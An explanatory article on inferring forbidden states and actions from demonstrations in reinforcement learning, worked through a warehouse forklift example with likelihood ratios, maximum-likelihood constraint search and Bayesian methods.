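# When the absence of demonstrations is evidence that states or actions are forbidden

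## What question does a never-visited region raise?

Constraint inference means working out, from examples of someone's behaviour, which places or actions that person treats as off limits. It is a form of learning from demonstrations, in which a machine records a person or another program at work and draws conclusions it can use in its own tasks. Most of the research concerns robots and self-driving cars. Writing out every rule for such a machine is slow, and people tend to leave out the obvious ones. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the kitchen. People who ask a friend to make toast don't add a reminder not to break the plates, but a household robot may need to be told that rule or learn it.

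The evidence of a rule that forbids a state or action is mostly in what people don't do, but people leave most things undone for other reasons. A driver who never enters a certain corridor may be obeying a sign, may have no business there, or may have no way in. The driving record is the same in all three cases, so a never-visited region raises the question of when a learner can conclude that it is off limits.

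### States, actions, rewards and constraints

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this as a loop. At each time step, the agent (the decision-maker) is in some *state*, a description of the current situation such as a vehicle's position and speed. It picks an *action*, such as turning left, then lands in a new state and receives a numerical *reward*. Its goal is to make the total reward over the whole run as large as possible. Rewards can be negative. For example, designers often give a robot −1 for every time step it spends in a maze, so that the quickest escape earns the highest total. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

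A *constraint* is a set of states, actions or state-action pairs that no trajectory may contain. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a general model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, the speed limit rules out every state above 100 km/h, and the engine's limited power rules out every action that would accelerate the car by more than 4 m/s².

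Unlike a penalty, a constraint holds no matter how much reward violating it would bring. According to *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), a self-driving car has to avoid collisions outright, so it should not weigh a collision against a shorter journey.

### The learning problem

Constraint inference works backwards from behaviour to constraints, whereas ordinary planning starts from rewards and constraints and produces behaviour. The learner has demonstrations, which are observed trajectories of a *demonstrator*, the person or program whose behaviour it studies. It also has a *nominal model*, which includes the states, the actions, and each action's results and reward, but leaves out the unknown constraints. It has to find constraints that explain the demonstrations when added to the nominal model.

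Most methods take the reward as known because behaviour alone doesn't determine both the reward and the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of the two can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers fix one and infer the other. Assuming a known reward is often reasonable. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most tasks come in the form "do this, but without doing those other things", and that the "do this" part is usually easy to write down. When it isn't, the learner can sometimes estimate the reward from a setting that lacks the constraint. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people crossing an empty floor to estimate how much walkers care about distance. With that estimate as the nominal reward, their method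 could detect an obstacle from the paths people took once it was in place.

Suppose a forklift driver in a small warehouse carries goods from a loading dock to a packing table along one of three aisles. Each time step gives a reward of −1, so a trip totals −2 by the short aisle, −4 by the middle aisle and −8 by the long aisle. The building also contains a sealed room with no door. The learner has the floor plan and the rewards but not the site's safety rules. It observes three trips, and the driver takes the middle aisle each time.

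| Place | Reward for a trip through it | Demonstrations that enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | −2 | 0 |
| Middle aisle | −4 | 3 |
| Long aisle | −8 | 0 |
| Sealed room | no trip possible | 0 |

A robot will take over the driver's job next week. Which parts of the floor should it keep out of?

### What a visit shows, and what a missing visit does not

Suppose first that the driver obeys the rules, whatever they are. Then a single trip down the middle aisle is enough to show that it is permitted, but we can't infer anything about the other places. Peng and Billard (2024) base their method on this asymmetry in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. They label every state in a demonstration as feasible. They leave states unlabeled if they appear only in trajectories generated by a reward-seeking program,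 because such a trajectory may mix permitted and forbidden states without any indication of which are which.

We can be certain that a visited region is permitted only if we assume that the driver never breaks the rules. If the driver cut through the short aisle once, against the rules, the learner would take that aisle to be permitted. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. The rule must also hold at all times, because drivers may still use an aisle by day if it is closed only at night.

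Demonstrations that obey the rules do not, by themselves, show whether an unvisited place is forbidden. The warehouse has three unvisited places, each either forbidden or not, so there are eight possible sets of rules. All eight fit the three trips, including the one that forbids nothing. Chou and colleagues did the same count on a grid of 25 cells, which can be divided into safe and unsafe cells in 2²⁵, or about 33 million, ways. Four safe demonstrations cut that number to 256, or 2⁸, because they showed that the cells the demonstrators entered were safe but left the other eight undetermined. The number fell to three only when the researchers also used the available moves and the fact that the demonstrators were minimising path length.

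A learner must make assumptions about what the demonstrator wanted and could do before it can infer anything from a missing visit. Given those assumptions, a never-visited region (a set of states or actions that appears in no demonstration) has three possible explanations. It may be *forbidden*, *irrelevant* (permitted but of no use for the task), or *unreachable* (no sequence of actions leads there).

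Each unused place in the warehouse has a different natural explanation. The short aisle looks forbidden. It is open on the floor plan and is the best route, yet the driver gave up two points of reward on every trip to avoid it, which a rule against using it would explain. How strongly three trips support that explanation has to be calculated. The long aisle looks irrelevant. A driver free to use it would still have preferred the middle aisle, so we would expect it to be unused with or without a rule. The sealed room is unreachable, so no driver could have entered it even if it were allowed.

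A region that is irrelevant or unreachable may still be forbidden. There may be a rule against the long aisle, and the room may have been walled up because it is full of asbestos, but the trips give little or no evidence of such rules. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three candidate constraints for one demonstrated path. All three are valid explanations because the path violates none of them, but only the one in the centre accounts for the demonstrator's detour. The other two, at the edges, hardly affect the behaviour.

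The inference that the short aisle is forbidden is only as good as the nominal model. The aisle's floor may be rough and the driver may be carrying glass. In that case the driver wants something that the reward leaves out, and no rule is needed to explain the detour. Or a fallen pallet may block the aisle, and the floor plan is out of date. Inferring a constraint is less of a mistake in this second case, since Scobee and Sastry count physical impossibilities as constraints along with legal ones, provided that the nominal model does not already contain them. A wall on the floor plan already makes a room unreachable in the model, whereas the learner has to discover a pallet that the plan omits. The robot should probably keep out of the aisle whether the reason is a pallet or a rule.

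Actions raise the same question. If the driver never reverses, site rules may forbid it, the truck may have no reverse gear, or there may be no point in reversing because the packing table lies straight ahead. Scobee and Sastry found an example in a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where a traveller goes from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one and loses reward with distance. The environment forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. Their method found other constraints but missed this one, even though its reasoning was correct. A traveller heading right would almost never choose that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was, in their word, "unsurprising".

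### The cost of each mistake

Missing that prohibition does no harm as long as nobody has a reason to travel up and to the left, but missing others can be dangerous. Anwar and colleagues open their paper with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion occupies the lower, quicker one. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The robot trains in a simulator with no lion, so if it only maximises reward, it learns to take the lower bridge and gets eaten in the real world. The expert's choice of the longer route was reason enough for the robot to avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

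The opposite mistake is a *false prohibition*, a permitted region that the learner wrongly marks as forbidden. It is harder to notice because it doesn't affect performance on the demonstrated task. A robot that treats everything outside the middle aisle as off limits will reproduce the driver's three trips perfectly, but it can't fetch a box from the long aisle. Kim and colleagues warn that a constraint that forbids everything the expert left undone, safe or not, is likely to generalise poorly once the reward changes. They also concede that it is unclear how to choose between constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits. A robot that reaches such a state still has to act, and whether it should treat the state as safe or unsafe is a separate decision from what the demonstrations support.

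### From inverse reinforcement learning to constraint inference

The older problem is to infer what someone wants. Scobee and Sastry trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control system is optimal for. Ng and Russell brought the question into reinforcement learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which aims to recover a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits all behaviour. The same ambiguity later arose in constraint inference.

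A method that learns only rewards can represent a rule only as a penalty, and a penalty that explains behaviour in one situation may fail in another. For example, the learner could explain the three warehouse trips by a penalty of 3 on the short aisle. The short aisle is then worth −5, which is worse than the middle aisle's −4, so the penalty explains why the driver avoided it. But if the middle aisle is closed for repairs, the robot must choose between −5 for the short aisle and −8 for the long way round, so it takes the short aisle. A robot that had learned a constraint would take the long way round. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to argue that constraints and penalties generalise differently even when they explain the original behaviour equally well.

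Work on learning constraints picked up in 2018, according to Peng and Billard. That year Chou and colleagues proposed that if a demonstration is both safe and optimal, every trajectory that scores better on the same objective and satisfies the known limits must break some unknown constraint. In 2019 Scobee and Sastry ranked candidate constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. In 2021 Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network, so that the method could handle continuous positions and speeds. By then there were two traditions. Methods from control theory need few demonstrations but usually require the equations of motion. Methods from reinforcement learning can do without the equations, but they typically explore by trial and error and may break the constraints they are trying to learn. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality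 and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines the two. Its system learns from safe demonstrations how the machine moves, then generates trajectories close to the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward. It uses these as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour, on the assumption that an expert who was free to do better would have done so.

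## When does a missing visit count as evidence of a prohibition?

The forklift driver avoided the short aisle, the long aisle and the sealed room on all three trips. A driver who obeys a rule against entering a place avoids it every time. Avoiding a place is therefore evidence of a rule only to the extent that a driver without that rule would have been likely to enter it.

### The likelihood ratio

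A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the data support a prohibition. It is the probability of the data if a region is forbidden, divided by their probability if it is permitted. A ratio of 1 means the data have no bearing on the question, and a ratio of 100 means they are 100 times more probable if the region is forbidden.

To calculate it, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Scobee and Sastry use one that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. A *Boltzmann demonstrator* picks each permitted trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so good trajectories are common and bad ones are rare but possible. If a trajectory's total reward is R, its weight is eᴿ. Dividing by Z, the sum of the weights of all permitted trajectories, turns the weights into probabilities:

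P(trajectory) = eᴿ / Z

A rule against entering a region reduces the weight of every trajectory that enters it to zero. The other trajectories keep their weights because the rule doesn't change their rewards. Let p be the *entry probability*, the chance that a demonstrator with no constraint on the region would enter it in one demonstration. The forbidden trajectories held a share p of the total weight Z, so the new total is (1 − p)Z. Each remaining trajectory now has probability eᴿ / ((1 − p)Z), which is its old probability divided by 1 − p. The demonstrator still has to complete the task, so demonstrations that would have entered the region follow permitted trajectories instead.

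One demonstration that stays out of the region therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p), whichever permitted route it takes. If N demonstrations are independent, their probabilities multiply, and so do the ratios:

likelihood ratio = (1 − p)⁻ᴺ

A quicker way to the same result is to compare two probabilities. A demonstrator who is free to enter the region, and does so with probability p each time, avoids it N times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, while one who may not enter avoids it with probability 1. This holds for any fixed p, whether or not the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, which supplies a value for p. The Boltzmann model also implies that the choice among permitted routes carries no further information, which may be false of real people. For example, a driver turned away from one aisle might always take the aisle next to it.

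The derivation also assumes that actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to worlds where they don't, such as a grid in which one step in ten slips in a random direction. A new constraint still rescales the probability of every demonstration that respects it, but the learner must compute the factor by working back step by step from the end of the task.

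### Three trips in the warehouse

The three aisles have rewards of −2, −4 and −8, so their weights are about 0.1353, 0.0183 and 0.0003. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability that a driver with no constraints takes each aisle: 0.879 for the short one, 0.119 for the middle one and 0.002 for the long one.

| Place | Entry probability | Ratio after one trip | Ratio after three trips |
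|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 0.879 | 8.26 | 563 |
| Long aisle | 0.002 | 1.002 | 1.007 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three trips are strong evidence of a rule against the short aisle but almost no evidence of one against the long aisle, which an unconstrained driver would have skipped 99.8% of the time. For the sealed room, the ratio is exactly 1 no matter how many trips the driver makes.

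Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same pattern in grid worlds. Forbidding an unvisited state raises the likelihood of the data greatly if the state lies on an optimal path, but hardly at all if it is at the periphery. They add that the effect shrinks when there are many alternative routes. If the warehouse had ten equally good aisles, each would have an entry probability of 0.1, and three trips that all missed a particular aisle would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.37.

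The ratio for one region also depends on what is forbidden elsewhere. If the site manager confirms that the short aisle is closed, the driver's only options are the middle aisle, with probability 0.982, and the long one, with probability 0.018. The ratio for the long aisle then rises from 1.002 to 1.018 per trip, because a driver who can't use the short aisle is more likely to take the long one.

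Marking one region as forbidden can also weaken the evidence that another is forbidden. In Scobee and Sastry's experiment with people walking around an obstacle, the method marked only some of the obstacle's cells as forbidden. Forbidding those cells already made visits to the others unlikely, so no further constraints were needed to explain why people didn't visit them.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

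By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a rule exists after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 563 therefore makes a rule 563 times more probable than no rule only if the two were equally probable beforehand. A learner that initially gives a rule a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1, it needs a ratio of 19 × 99 = 1,881. The number of demonstrations required is the natural logarithm of 1,881 divided by −ln(1 − p), rounded up.

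| Region | Entry probability | Demonstrations needed to go from 1% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 0.879 | 4 |
| A region entered in half of all runs | 0.5 | 11 |
| A region entered in one run in 20 | 0.05 | 147 |
| Long aisle, short aisle known to be closed | 0.018 | 416 |
| Long aisle, short aisle open | 0.0022 | 3,458 |
| A region entered in one run in 1,000 | 0.001 | 7,536 |

With this starting point, the driver's three trips raise the probability that the short aisle is forbidden from 1% to 85%, and a fourth would raise it to 98%. The probability for the long aisle stays at about 1%.

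Liu and colleagues note that methods of this kind assume "bounded rationality", meaning that an expert has some chance of taking every permitted action, including poor ones. In principle, then, any permitted region that the demonstrator can reach will eventually appear in the data. But few people will record a driver 7,536 times, and the rules, the floor and the driver may all change in the meantime.

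With realistic amounts of data, missing visits quickly become weaker evidence of a prohibition with distance from the demonstrated routes. McPherson and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid. The first three constraints it added made the demonstrations far more probable, but the gains dropped off after the fourth. For the sixth, the method wrongly picked a cell on the edge of the demonstrated area instead of one of the real constraints outside it.

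### Absence of evidence

Philosophers have debated the same inference under the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto is false in many ordinary cases. For example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear came by. For this to hold, the observer must not already be certain, tracks must be more probable with a bear than without one, and the observer must take account of everything else that is known. Somebody must also have looked, since a person who stays indoors sees no tracks either way.

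In the warehouse, a visit corresponds to the tracks, and the hypothesis is that the place is permitted. The sealed room fails the second condition because nobody would visit it whether or not it was permitted. The short aisle easily meets that condition.

The strength of the evidence an absence provides is harder to settle than its direction. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replies to the philosopher Elliott Sober on this question. Both accept that if finding something would support a hypothesis, then looking and failing to find it must count against the hypothesis at least a little. According to Strevens, Sober charitably reads the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as saying that absence is often only very weak evidence. Strevens proposes that the trouble is that such evidence lacks objectivity. In Strevens's example, an expedition looks for fossils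 of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would show that the form existed, whatever anyone believed about the odds. But the weight of a failure depends on how the animals lived, how often they fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists can therefore agree on the direction of the evidence and still disagree on its size, and Strevens thinks agreement on direction is worthless without some agreement on size.

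Demonstrations have the same asymmetry. A visit by an obedient driver shows that a state is allowed whatever the entry probability, but the weight of a missing visit depends entirely on that probability. The probability comes from the nominal model, not from the recordings, so the formula is only as objective as the reward function used in it. Two learners with the same three trips but different reward functions may both count the trips as evidence for a rule, one with a ratio of 563 and the other with a ratio barely above 1.

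### Dislike or prohibition?

A rough floor in the short aisle could also explain the missing visits, without a rule. If the driver's dislike of the floor lowers the reward by six points, the aisle is worth −8 and the probability of entering it is below 0.02. The driver will then avoid the aisle on nearly every trip, even if no rule forbids it.

A learner that allows for this might start with a 1% chance of a rule, a 4% chance that there is no rule but the driver dislikes the floor, and a 95% chance of neither. After the three trips, these become about 20%, 76% and 3%. The trips make it very unlikely that nothing is wrong with the aisle, but they hardly distinguish a rule from a dislike. The likelihood ratio for a rule is 25, compared with 563 when the learner assumed it knew the reward. Each further trip favours a rule over a dislike by a factor of only 1.018, so the learner needs 243 trips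 to become 95% sure of a rule, instead of four.

Uncertainty about the entry probability never strengthens this evidence, and usually weakens it. The learner has to average (1 − p)ᴺ over the possible values of p, and the result is at least as large as (1 − p)ᴺ calculated from the average p. In the example, the average entry probability for a driver with no rule is 0.84. Using only that average would give a ratio of 264, which is more than ten times too high. A method that uses a single best guess of the reward makes this mistake whenever the guess is uncertain.

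The learner can't recover the reward from the same demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, where a rule limits the second action to three quarters of all choices. If the expert chooses the second action that often, we can raise its reward by any amount without changing the best permitted behaviour. Similarly, a driver barred from the short aisle never shows what using it would have been worth, so the learner has to get that information from another source.

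The source of the learner's rewards must not already reflect the rule. Peng and Billard assume that the known reward contains no penalty for breaking the unknown constraint. If the warehouse's bonus scheme already fined drivers for using the short aisle, and the learner took its rewards from that scheme, the fine would explain the detour, and the detour would no longer be evidence of a separate rule.

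Another approach is to watch people who want different things. Shah and colleagues simulated 20 trips across a six-by-six grid, half by a traveller who likes grass and half by one who likes rocks, with water forbidden to both. Their method sorted the unlabelled trips into two groups, estimated each group's preferences, and looked for unvisited tiles whose prohibition would make the whole set of trips more probable. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither traveller had used. The researchers warn that a badly chosen threshold can cause the method to treat a tile that the demonstrators "simply disliked" as forbidden.

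Modelling two sets of preferences instead of one helped little. Over 50 repetitions, the method wrongly marked 2.1% of permitted tiles as forbidden with two sets and 2.2% with one, and results varied between repetitions by much more than this difference. Mixed tastes also can't help where all the drivers agree. If every driver hates the rough floor, the short aisle will look forbidden however many drivers the learner watches.

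### Careless and disobedient demonstrators

The warehouse figures also assume a particular degree of care. In Scobee and Sastry's full model a number β multiplies the reward. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. The calculations so far used β = 1. The same three trips give very different ratios for other values:

| β | Short aisle | Long aisle |
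|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 563 | 1.007 |
| 2 | 172,000 | 1.00002 |

If the driver is careless, it is less surprising that they never take the best route and slightly more surprising that they never take the worst one. A learner who overestimates the driver's care will therefore be too confident that the short aisle is forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives a similar warning about methods that assume optimal behaviour. Given suboptimal demonstrations, its method is expected to learn different constraints, under which the flawed behaviour is optimal.

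A driver may also break the rules now and then. The strict formula assumes this never happens, so one trip through the short aisle makes the ratio zero. If the learner instead expects a driver to ignore a rule against the aisle on one trip in ten, the ratio for each trip that avoids the aisle is 0.9/(1 − p), and three such trips give 410, not much less than before. A fourth trip that goes through the aisle multiplies this by 0.1/0.879, leaving a ratio of 47. That is still decent evidence of a rule, which is arguably the right conclusion about a driver who avoids the best route on three trips out of four.

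### Habits and missing recordings

Scobee and Sastry multiply the probabilities of the demonstrations "assuming independence", but habit breaks that assumption. The driver may have picked the middle aisle on the first day for no particular reason and stuck with it. If the second and third trips just repeat the first, they add no evidence, and the ratio is 8.26 instead of 563. If each later trip has an even chance of repeating the one before, the ratio is about 26. Three drivers who all learned the route from the same colleague provide hardly more evidence than one driver with a habit. And a driver who has never heard of the short aisle has zero probability of entering it, even though it is open and the floor plan shows it.

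Recordings can also go missing before the learner sees them. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who covers up any bear tracks, so clean snow is no evidence about bears. Similarly, a faulty camera in the warehouse's short aisle could keep trips through it out of the data set. If the camera loses every such trip, the ratio for the short aisle is exactly 1. If it loses nine in ten, 42% of the surviving recordings from an unconstrained driver would still show the short aisle, and three recordings without it would give a ratio of about 5.

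Removing runs from the data can leave the evidence of a prohibition intact. For random environments, Scobee and Sastry assume that whoever supplies the demonstrations has selected runs that respect the constraints, so a run that slid into a forbidden state by chance never appears. Those runs would have stayed in the data if the state had been permitted, so the gap exists because of the rule. For filtered data, the p in the formula should be the chance that a surviving recording would show a visit if the region were permitted. Estimating p requires knowing how the recordings were chosen as well as how the driver chose the route.

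## Why does maximum likelihood forbid everything that was never done?

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the hypothesis under which the data are most probable. Forbidding a region that nobody entered multiplies the probability of the demonstrations by 1/(1 − p) for each demonstration, where p is the entry probability. Since p can't be negative, this ratio is never below 1, so forbidding the region makes the demonstrations more probable or leaves their probability unchanged. A maximum likelihood learner that may forbid any combination of state-action pairs can therefore always forbid one more pair that the demonstrator didn't use without lowering the likelihood.

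Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that if the hypothesis class (the constraints the learner can consider) contains every possible set of state-action pairs, the highest-likelihood choice is to forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations. They call this the "trivial solution". For example, a nine-by-nine grid with moves in eight directions has up to 648 pairs of a cell and a move. If a single demonstration uses eight of these pairs, the trivial solution forbids all the others, up to 640.

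Forbidding everything that was never done would do no harm with unlimited demonstrations, because a Boltzmann demonstrator eventually takes every permitted route. With only a few demonstrations, the learner also forbids permitted routes that the demonstrator happened not to take. Maximum likelihood selects the hypothesis that makes the demonstrations most probable, however small the margin. In the warehouse, once the short aisle is assumed closed, the driver's three trips are only 1.06 times more probable if the long aisle is closed too, but a maximum-likelihood learner still concludes that both are closed.

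### From likelihood to probability mass

Scobee and Sastry's method for avoiding the trivial solution starts from the Boltzmann demonstrator, also known as the *maximum entropy* model. Shah and colleagues, who still used this model in 2026, explain that it matches the average features of the expert's behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible. If N demonstrations are independent and all respect a set of constraints C, their joint probability is

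P(demonstrations | C) = (product of the demonstrations' weights eᴿ) / Z(C)ᴺ

Here Z(C) is the sum of the weights of all trajectories that C permits. If any demonstration violates C, the probability is zero.

The demonstrations and their rewards are given, so the learner can't change the numerator. It can increase the likelihood only by forbidding trajectories, which makes Z(C) smaller. A constraint reduces Z(C) by a fraction equal to the entry probability of the region it forbids, so maximising the likelihood means removing as much probability mass as possible from the nominal model without removing a demonstration.

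| Closed aisles | Z(C) | Probability mass removed | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1540 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Long | 0.1537 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Short | 0.0187 | 0.879 | 0.947 |
| Short and long | 0.0183 | 0.881 | 1 |

The last row has the highest likelihood, although nearly all of the improvement comes from closing the short aisle. Closing the sealed room as well changes none of these figures, so maximum likelihood does not determine whether to close it.

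### A greedy search that stops early

Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to avoid the trivial solution. An engineer could restrict the learner to a library of plausible constraints. The learner could pay a penalty for each constraint it adds, but it would then have to compare every combination of constraints, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. They chose the third option, which is to add constraints one at a time and stop early. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property that several states or actions may share). The algorithm repeats four steps:

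1. Work out how a demonstrator would behave under the constraints found so far, and what proportion of trajectories would contain each candidate at least once.
2. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Pick the remaining candidate with the highest proportion.
4. Measure how much closer this candidate would bring the model's predictions to the demonstrations. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, add the constraint and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

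The search resembles the maximum coverage problem, in which a planner chooses a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible, as when a city places a few fire stations to reach the most houses. Finding the exact best choice is NP-hard, but a greedy method, which takes the best remaining option each time, is guaranteed after i choices to have removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability mass that the best i constraints would have removed. That fraction is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two, and never less than about 63%. The guarantee covers only the mass removed, and the trivial solution removes the most. Removing a lot of mass is therefore not evidence that the constraints are real, and the stopping rule has to protect against false prohibitions.

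To measure the improvement in step 4, Scobee and Sastry use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which shows how badly a model's probabilities fit the observed frequencies:

KL divergence = sum over trajectories of (observed frequency) × ln(observed frequency / model probability)

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, and large when the model gives a low probability to something that happens often. In the warehouse, every observed trip uses the middle aisle, so the sum has one term. The nominal model gives that aisle a probability of 0.119, so the divergence is ln(1/0.119) = 2.13. Closing the short aisle raises the probability to 0.982 and cuts the divergence by 2.11, to 0.018. Closing the long aisle afterwards would cut it by only another 0.018, to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments,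 the method closes the short aisle and leaves the long one open.

They preferred this measure to the probability of the whole data set because the divergence depends only on the proportions of the demonstrations, not on how many there are. As a result, it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. One trip down the middle aisle gives the same reductions (2.11 and 0.018) as 300 trips, even though the likelihood ratio for the short aisle grows with every trip.

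Adding a constraint gives a reduction of −ln(1 − p), where p is the entry probability under the constraints found so far. A threshold of 0.1 therefore means a cutoff of about 9.5% for p. Whatever the sample size, the method forbids a region if no demonstration enters it and more than about 9.5% of unconstrained demonstrators would have entered it.

A cutoff of this kind can give odd results when there are few demonstrations. Suppose a warehouse has ten equally good aisles and the learner sees one trip. Each unused aisle has an entry probability of 10%, so the method closes one. This raises the entry probability of each remaining aisle to 11%, so the method closes another, and it continues until only the aisle in the demonstration is open. If there were eleven such aisles, the entry probability would be 9.1% and the method would close none. In both cases, one trip is poor evidence against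 any particular aisle.

### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on simulated travellers crossing a nine-by-nine grid. From 100 demonstrations, it identified a feature constraint, an action constraint and state constraints consistent with the real ones. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because forbidding such a rare move hardly reduced the divergence. More demonstrations of the same task would not have helped, because the cutoff does not depend on how many there are.

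They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, drawing ten fresh samples for each combination, and recorded what share of the selected constraints were false. Lower thresholds produced more false prohibitions. Larger samples reduced them because demonstrators had more chances to enter the permitted regions. If a permitted region lies just above the 9.5% cutoff, ten demonstrations all miss it 37% of the time, but 100 demonstrations almost never do. The worst results came from fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold. The predictions then fitted the demonstrations very closely even though many of the constraints were wrong, so a learner can't use a good fit to check whether it has forbidden too much.

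The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor, which the researchers divided into one-foot squares. The method marked part of the obstacle in the middle as forbidden. It also marked three squares of open floor. Scobee and Sastry don't explain these errors, but people going round an obstacle may keep to fewer paths than the model predicts, which would leave some squares emptier than expected. To mark the rest of the obstacle, the method would need a lower threshold, which they point out could cause more such errors.

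### A probability for each region

Maximum likelihood returns a single set of rules, which doesn't show that the decision about the long aisle was close. A Bayesian learner keeps that information. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible set of rules before it sees any data. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under those rules, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. The probability that a region is forbidden is the total posterior probability of all the sets of rules that forbid it.

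The table shows the results for the warehouse under two priors. In the first, each place independently has a 1% chance of being forbidden. In the second, all eight sets of rules are equally probable, so each place has a 50% chance.

| Place | After three trips, starting from 1% | After three trips, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 85% | 99.8% |
| Long aisle | 1.05% | 51.4% |
| Sealed room | 1% | 50% |

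The trips contain no information about the sealed room, so its posterior equals its prior. The probability for the long aisle barely changes either. For places like these, the Bayesian answer depends almost entirely on the prior, which somebody has to choose on other grounds, such as how many rules warehouses usually have.

The second column matters because Scobee and Sastry derive maximum likelihood from Bayes' theorem by assuming a uniform prior over constraints. Anwar and colleagues make the same assumption when they restate the problem. If every set of cells on an 81-cell grid is equally probable, the learner expects about 40 of the cells to be forbidden before it sees any demonstrations. In the warehouse, a uniform prior makes two sets of rules equally the most probable, at 26% each, and both forbid the long aisle. A learner that reports only one most probable set will therefore report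 that the aisle is forbidden, though the probability of this is 51.4%.

In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) replace the single answer with a posterior over possible answers. Their method, BICRL, treats each state as either forbidden or permitted and also estimates the penalty for entering a forbidden one. There are too many combinations to list, so BICRL samples them and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be under each candidate set and penalty. According to Liu and colleagues, it can then report either the most probable set or an average over the samples, which for a single state is the probability that it is forbidden.

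Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately and produces safer behaviour than earlier methods. It can also learn from fragments of trajectories, from imperfect demonstrators and in environments where actions have uncertain results. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using the posterior for *active learning*, in which the learner chooses what to ask about next. In the warehouse, a robot with the second prior could calculate that asking about the long aisle would be far more useful than asking about the short one. A maximum-likelihood learner would have marked both aisles as forbidden, with nothing to distinguish them.

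A posterior limits false prohibitions only if the prior makes constraints improbable. BICRL's prior does not; Liu and colleagues describe it as "uninformative." If that means each state starts with an even chance of being forbidden, then BICRL leaves that probability at around 50% for every irrelevant state. That estimate is reasonable without other information, but a person who knows that most of the floor is open could give a more accurate one.

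In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) reduce the dependence on the prior by collecting more informative data. People sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, so the data include some violations and the learner doesn't have to rely on absence alone. One simulated task had two zones to avoid, with penalties of 10 and 100, and 60 demonstrations in each of three groups. The learner had a separate on/off switch for each feature, showing whether the feature was a constraint, and it correctly identified the two zones. A comparison method without the switches also gave weight to features unrelated to the constraints.

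In another test, a simulated running robot lost reward whenever it went more than eight units forward. The new method located the limit with a mean squared error of 0.07. The method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* had an error of 69.7 and tended to put the limit close to the starting point, forbidding nearly the whole track. The comparison was uneven because the new method had 100 good demonstrations and 100 labelled as bad, while the older one had 200 that all counted as good, including some that broke the constraint.

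Even with ranked data, the new method gives arbitrary results where the demonstrations carry no information. The program changes one switch or weight at a time and decides whether to keep the change by comparing likelihoods, without a prior. If no demonstration involves a feature, flipping its switch doesn't change the likelihood, so the program accepts every flip and the switch is on about half the time.

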